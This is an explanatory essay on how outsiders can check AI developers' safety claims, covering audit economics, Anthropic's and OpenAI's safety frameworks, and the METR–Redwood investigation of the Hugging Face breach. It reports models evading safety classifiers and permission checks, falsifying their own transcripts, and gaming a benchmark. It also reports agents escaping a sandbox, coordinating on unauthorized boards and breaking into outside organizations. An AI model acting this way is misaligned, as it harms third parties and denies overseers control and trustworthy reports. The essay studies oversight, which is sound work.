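# Private assurance and self-regulation of AI developers' safety claims: capacity, access and accountability

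## What safety assurance is and why outsiders need it

Safety assurance means giving other people justified confidence in a safety claim by checking it against evidence. In artificial intelligence, most such claims come from the companies that develop the models. A developer may claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that it behaves well, that its safeguards hold, or that the company's safety practice is sound. Users, investors, insurers and governments rely on these claims but can rarely check them. It is not settled who should do so on their behalf. Candidates include the developers themselves, evaluators they invite in, commercial auditors, an industry standards body, state-designated private verifiers, and public authorities.

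Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, contains a claim of this kind. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" in the company's own safety policy. A model past that threshold could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that the model has reached the lower CB-1 threshold, which means it could give real help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

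To believe the CB-2 claim, an outsider would need some reason to think that the tests measure the right thing. The automated tests include designing RNA sequences and predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, and someone has to judge how well a score on such tasks indicates the skill of a weapons expert. The outsider would also need to know that the testers switched the safeguards off, that the model performed as well as it could, that Anthropic left out no awkward results, and that the model it tested is the model it sells. Anthropic addresses several of these points in the card, but those answers are also its own claims. It ran most of the evaluations in-house. In its summary, it cites outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to support its finding on automated AI research, but cites none for the CB-2 judgment.

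A careful reader can find weak arguments in a system card, but not facts that it leaves out. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that this earlier Anthropic card is in places more reassuring than its evidence supports. It says the rating of "very low" alignment risk relied on AI models acting as judges and on behavioral measures that may not capture what they are supposed to. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, which would be hard to show from a document alone. In the September card, Anthropic itself raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

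### The market for lemons

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows much more than the other. The standard account of the damage it does is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should sell. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, and nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the cars on offer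 are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no car sells.

The market collapses because only the owners know how good their cars are. If they knew as little about their own cars as buyers do, the average car would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and trade would go ahead. Akerlof concluded more generally that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that disappears because buyers cannot recognize it.

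Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see the same mechanism among AI developers. A careless company can make similar claims to a cautious one while spending less, and a customer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay the cautious one more.

Akerlof lists several market remedies for lemons, including guarantees, brand names, chains and the licensing of professions. Most of them work because buyers learn about a product's quality after they buy it. A driver whose car breaks down claims on the guarantee or never buys that brand again. This feedback is weaker for AI safety. The harm may be rare. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a customer who inspects 1,000 runs still has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The harm may also be slow to appear, since a person who learns something dangerous from a model might act on it years later,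 and nobody might trace the act back to the model. And the harm often falls on third parties. The company that buys a coding model is seldom the victim of a cyberattack that somebody else commits with it, so the people with the strongest interest in the model's safety are not customers who could stop buying it.

AI developers also differ from used-car sellers who hide known faults, because they may not know their own models' faults, as Anthropic's admission of uncertainty about CB-2 suggests. Brundage and colleagues cite developers' limited understanding, as well as their incentives, as a reason for outside checks. An assessor may therefore have to find out things that nobody yet knows, which is harder than getting information from a reluctant company.

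Akerlof thought that government intervention could sometimes improve such markets, and that private institutions might also arise to do so. He warned that these private institutions tend to be large and few, and that concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own" can develop.

### Kinds of checking

In self-assessment, the developer does the checking, as when Anthropic tested its own model against its own CB-2 threshold. Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still stays inside the companies. Insiders know the system best and can test it throughout development. But their employer is competing on speed and market position while deciding whether its own product is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues note that safety teams can come under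 pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations, and so do third parties, meaning assessors who are neither the developer nor its customer. The testing company Gray Swan, for example, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own benchmarks, keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes every result. One benchmark measures the chance that a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards will obtain help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan put it at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can be used to compare developers, but not to determine whether 1.4% is good enough.

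An audit checks claims and practices against stated requirements and ends in a written opinion, as the yearly audit of a company's accounts does. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for the most advanced AI developers that covers the whole organization, including its information security, the models it uses only internally, and how it makes safety decisions. They also propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit can support. Several of them work at organizations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional stake in the idea. The argument for these audits does not depend on that stake, but their optimism about a private market in audits perhaps deserves slight skepticism.

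Certification is a certifier's formal statement that an organization or product meets a standard. An AI company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this for British certifiers. Akerlof's essay shows why certifiers need this check. He observed that a school diploma certifies ability, but employers discount it when they do not trust the school, which hurts able pupils. A careful AI developer with a certificate from a lax certifier would be in much the same position.

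### What an assessor can see

An assessor with only query access, often called black-box access, sends inputs to the model as a customer would and studies the outputs. This is enough to catch a failing safeguard, but it is a poor way to measure capabilities that a safeguard blocks. If Fable 5.1 refuses a question about a pathogen, the assessor can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have answered.

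Evaluators can avoid that obstacle by querying a model with its safeguards off. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and engages outside evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. On a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Someone with access only to the public product could not have repeated the test or challenged Anthropic's interpretation of the result.

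Even a model without safeguards may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluation awareness is one reason to give assessors white-box access, which lets them also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal states as it works. Anthropic's own staff used white-box analysis to judge how far they could rely on their alignment tests.

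Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should have access to more than the model, including training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. According to the September card, for example, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled, all in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outsider can confirm that figure only with the logs and an account of what the monitoring covered. And if a manager pressed a safety team to finish early, interviews with the team might reveal it even if nobody had recorded it.

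Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access, because details of a safeguard can help an attacker and details of training are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential acquirers. They suggest precautions such as letting a few members of the audit team read the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also expect less of the evidence to be public in future, because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally and may publish less about others for fear of misuse. For now, access to non-public material usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

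### Discovery and reporting

That last power matters because an assessor who finds a fault helps the public only if the public hears of it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, by DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is good. DeAngelo's definition has the advantage of separating two ways an audit can fail, because it multiplies the chance that the auditor discovers a breach by the chance that the auditor then reports it.

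An assessor's ability to discover problems depends on its capacity and access, which means having skilled people, time, computing power and sight of the evidence. Whether it reports what it finds depends on its independence and accountability. It has reason to stay quiet if it fears losing the client or if its contract lets the client block publication, and reason to speak if it faces penalties for a false clean report. DeAngelo linked audit quality to auditor size because an auditor with many clients has more to lose if it shields one of them and the others find out. This is less reassuring in AI, where there are so few leading developers that any one of them can provide a large part of an assessor's work. Experiments in other industries have also tested how much it matters who pays the auditor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report on the growing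 use of outside evaluators by Anthropic and OpenAI, describes doubts about both discovery and reporting, because it covers the state of the science and the independence of the field.

An invented example shows how the parts combine. Let *p* be the chance, before any audit, that a developer's safety claim is false. Let *d* be the chance that the auditor discovers the falsehood if there is one, and *r* the chance that it reports what it has discovered. Assume no false alarms, so that a true claim always gets a clean report. A false claim gets a clean report whenever discovery or reporting fails, which has probability 1 − *dr*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a claim is false even though the auditor has cleared it is

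*p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + 1 − *p*].

In a hypothetical example, three auditors each review the same 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, so *p* is 20%. The first is a generalist firm of middling skill that usually reports the false claims it finds. The second is a captive expert that finds nearly all of them but reports few. The third is an independent expert.

| Auditor | *d* | *r* | False claims exposed | False claims cleared | All clean reports | Chance that a cleared claim is false |
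|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist firm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80 | 120 | 920 | 13.0% |
| Captive expert | 0.9 | 0.3 | 54 | 146 | 946 | 15.4% |
| Independent expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 162 | 38 | 838 | 4.5% |

The captive expert is less useful to an outsider than the generalist. Even if it found every problem but remained as reluctant to report them, 14.9% of the claims it cleared would still be false. If it never reported any problems, its clean reports would leave the outsider with the original 20% chance that a claim is false.

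The arithmetic measures only what outsiders may believe, and findings kept from them can still do good. If the captive expert privately tells the developer about the 126 false claims it does not report, the developer may fix the problems. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by the British and American governments that found problems, which developers then addressed. They also suggest that developers who expect a review may invest in safeguards earlier, which would lower *p*. False alarms would also change the numbers. If the generalist wrongly failed one true claim in ten, the chance that a claim it cleared was false would rise from 13.0% to 14.3%.

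In practice nobody publishes *d* and *r*. Outsiders have to infer them from the terms on which an assessor works, and the same five questions apply whether the assessor is a company's own safety team or a government institute:

- What does the assessor see: the public product, an unguarded version, the weights, the records, the staff?
- What resources does it have, in people, money, computing power and time?
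- Who pays it, and can the payer end the arrangement?
- What may it publish, and does the developer have a say over the text or the timing?
- What follows from a bad finding? A developer might have to delay a release, lose a certificate or pay a fine, or it might be free to carry on as before.

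## Companies checking themselves: Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. GovAI adds that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

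A framework works in five steps. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability and tests new models for that capability. Named people inside the company read the results and decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. It then publishes a system card or a similar report. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches one threshold if it gives a "novice" with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

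### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It has four thresholds. Two are for models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third is for models with so much access and autonomy inside an important organization, most likely an AI company, that they could commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth is for models that could automate research. Anthropic measures this by whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

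For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits only to its own plans. Once a model can automate research, for example, Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state could not do catastrophic harm by stealing the model. Its own plans at that point include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behavior. It does not guarantee that these measures will meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

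This separation replaced the best-known promise in the earlier versions, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

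Suppose instead that Anthropic and two rivals are level, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic has no lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither commitment applies. A company would probably also feel the most pressure to skip a safeguard in this situation.

Anthropic argues in its defense that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally, but he also writes that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints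 is better than commitments a company will not keep. The critic thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Both points seem partly right. A promise that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was worth less than it appeared, but removing it also took away the clearest test an outsider could apply. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its change log in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond the two it lists. It would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken that commitment.

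Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades itself on them. In April it reported that it had met two of them by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

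The second document, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months. It describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections exist and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, which a product's system card might omit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the report and make the resulting decisions on development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

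Version 3.0 also requires outside review of a report, but only if the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. If they do, the reviewer receives an almost complete report and has 30 days to comment publicly. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct. These are good terms for an assessor, though Anthropic may not often have to offer them.

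Anthropic has changed the policy several times since February, strengthening some checks and weakening others. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, although the review can be private. Version 3.0 required separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic promised only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback. It had also promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises this to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions.

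In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying the new one better matched the threat that concerned it. A model met the February threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The CB-2 threshold in the September system card sounds harder to reach, since it requires a model that could functionally replace rare experts. Anthropic may well have had good scientific reasons for the change, but its finding that Mythos 5.1 "falls short" depends partly on a threshold it had revised a few months earlier.

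### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. Until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

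OpenAI staff begin with automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are enough, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

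Management also controls who does this work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team had left that role without a public announcement. OpenAI had moved his predecessor to other work in July 2024, also without announcing it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger the Critical rules. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

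*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1, using the 2025 thresholds. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, during which the model discovered and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

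In the same document, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In one set of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave models very hard or impossible tasks in an environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on September 3, which came 27 days after the first warning.

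These results are useful, but the framework contains no figure to compare them with. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one attempt in 12 got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, and the framework requires only that all the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for High models. The same objection applies to the Critical decision. The published evidence can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) logs amendments to Astra's system card, and on September 22 it recorded that it had updated some alignment tests and added the new results in an appendix.

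Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule to halt development also depends on interpretation. It paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls in the meantime. This was consistent with the rule if "cannot rule out" did not count as reaching the threshold, or if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided both questions itself.

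Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report of September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

### The case for self-governance, and the case against

Astra's history is good evidence for leaving these decisions with the company. OpenAI had the model, its safeguards and the people who understood both. It announced its August warning the day after reaching the conclusion, and a regulator would be unlikely to learn of the problem and act as quickly. OpenAI also made real sacrifices. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that new monitoring, now mandatory for the most capable training runs, added about 20% to their computing needs.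 OpenAI delayed one flagship model and shelved another, and no law appears to have forced it to do either.

OpenAI paused training in late September. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* described this as the company's second pause in three months and said it came after OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks on US federal government websites.

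But both pauses came after something had gone wrong outside the company. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI admitted it had never been monitoring the model that escaped in July. Being best placed to know its own systems helps a company only if it monitors them. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly because OpenAI announced them, so they must rely on the company's account of how much training stopped.

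A deeper problem is that the company writes the rule, interprets it and can change it. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Some had not been designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

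Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, because outsiders were unlikely to discover them. The longer interval may also have been sensible. But Anthropic itself judged how much missing the deadline mattered and set the new one. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company assess for itself when it may relax its safeguards. It may do so if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

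### Who discovered the 2026 incidents

If companies know their systems best, they should be the first to notice when a model enters somebody else's computers, and should tell the victim promptly. The evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed on both points. The dates for Hugging Face below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

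| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned of it | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 for the breach, later in July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI agents entered Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | September 10 (the Australian government) | OpenAI |
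| Anthropic models breached three organizations in misconfigured tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |

Meta also disclosed an incident, and Google confirmed one after a press report.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the breach four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Self-assessment failed here because OpenAI had not yet discovered its agents' likely role, so it could not have chosen whether to report it. The Medicare case also raises a question about reporting, because OpenAI knew between 10 and 40 days before the Australian government did. A company may need some of that time to establish what happened, but a victim who hears earlier can check for damage and fix the security flaw sooner.

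Anthropic's record is also mixed. It disclosed its three breaches itself, but about three months or more after the earliest test. Without such disclosures, outsiders might never have connected these events with AI models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI had spent recent months reviewing its agents' activities and notifying affected organizations. This is an advantage of self-assessment, because OpenAI holds the records of what its agents did. But the table can include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't show how many a company missed or kept to itself.

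### Internal channels and the October dismissals

Employees who can safely report problems may be the best check on a company's claims. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, in case it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic promises to protect those who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 it expanded the reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It published the revised rules in March.

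Anthropic also reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its decisions were right, so it could miss a Risk Report that was on time and had all the required approvals but misjudged the risk.

Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern under a separate policy, and staff can ask for a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company investigates critical safety incidents and reports them externally. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from management. Such committees matter because they sit above the executives who make release decisions, but they depend on someone telling them what to ask about.

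In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they wrote to the company's oversight groups about their dismissal and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

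OpenAI said it dismissed the three because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In an October 9 statement quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was still committed to bringing in external assessors and would announce details within weeks.

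The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that he wrote that managers told him verbally he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

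Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept the evidence from its investigation private. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the three might have broken a reasonable rule. But both accounts concern how staff handled information, and by the researchers' account that information went to outside assessors. Colleagues who do not know exactly why the three were dismissed can't know how much they may safely tell METR. In their letter, the researchers warned that the dismissals were already having a chilling effect. Even if OpenAI acted properly, cautious employees may now say less, and an assessor that relies on them will learn less.

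### Grading the companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly compares AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The latest edition appeared in July 2026. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public information and whatever the companies supplied.

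Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last. No company received an A in any area. The report called all the companies' efforts to control existential risk "entirely inadequate". According to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the report also found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

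The index makes it harder for a company to weaken its policy unnoticed, and its graders do not work for the companies they grade. But they lacked the kind of inside access that METR later had at OpenAI. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so the graders had to rely on public information for four of the nine companies. A low grade may therefore reflect poor safety, poor disclosure or both. Mistral objected that the method did not suit a developer whose models anyone can download and modify. The grades also depend on the judgment of seven people working for an organization with strong views on the subject.

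The timing shows how much such an exercise can miss. The index appeared on July 7, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI's agents had already entered the Medicare portal, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests had begun in April.

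## An outside investigation: METR and the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

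The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible because the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

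On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the breach, and METR published another jointly with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

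### The terms

OpenAI asked for the inquiry, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Decoder reported that METR was urging AI companies to log incidents of this kind and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

The July 29 agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI had asked for the ExploitGym question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right fixes. The agreement also left out three topics from METR's own proposal for such inquiries: whether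 the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. This excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using since May. It also excluded most of what the agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they were still gaining access on July 19.

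The three researchers visited OpenAI three times between July 30 and August 16, for six days in total, and spoke with nine of its researchers. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The researchers could not query this model because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it even from its own staff. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

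OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except a general description of the scope and terms. It reviewed three rounds of drafts, and in response the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

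The published report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This safeguard is useful but limited, because if a company cut something important and would not let the assessors describe it, readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

### Testing whether the records were complete

The original plan was a single two-day visit. By the end of it, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

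During the second visit, the researchers tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them a much fuller set.

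With the new transcripts, they could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. If the true share were only 95%, the chance of matching at least 99 would be about 4%, so the sample supports their view that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. They put the share of the activity itself lower, at a little over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps.

An assessor who can't search a company's systems can therefore still check whether the company has handed over the relevant records, if there are two sets to compare. Both sets came from OpenAI, but it would be hard to trim a million messages and a thousand transcripts so that they still matched. The researchers could not make this comparison for the period before July 6. They saw one transcript from that period and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

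OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing the extra visits, since it could have held the researchers to the original two days. Their report would then have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would have missed one of its more troubling findings, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

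The board began on July 8, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a scorer, yet the agents spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, hoping to find information there about how the scorer worked.

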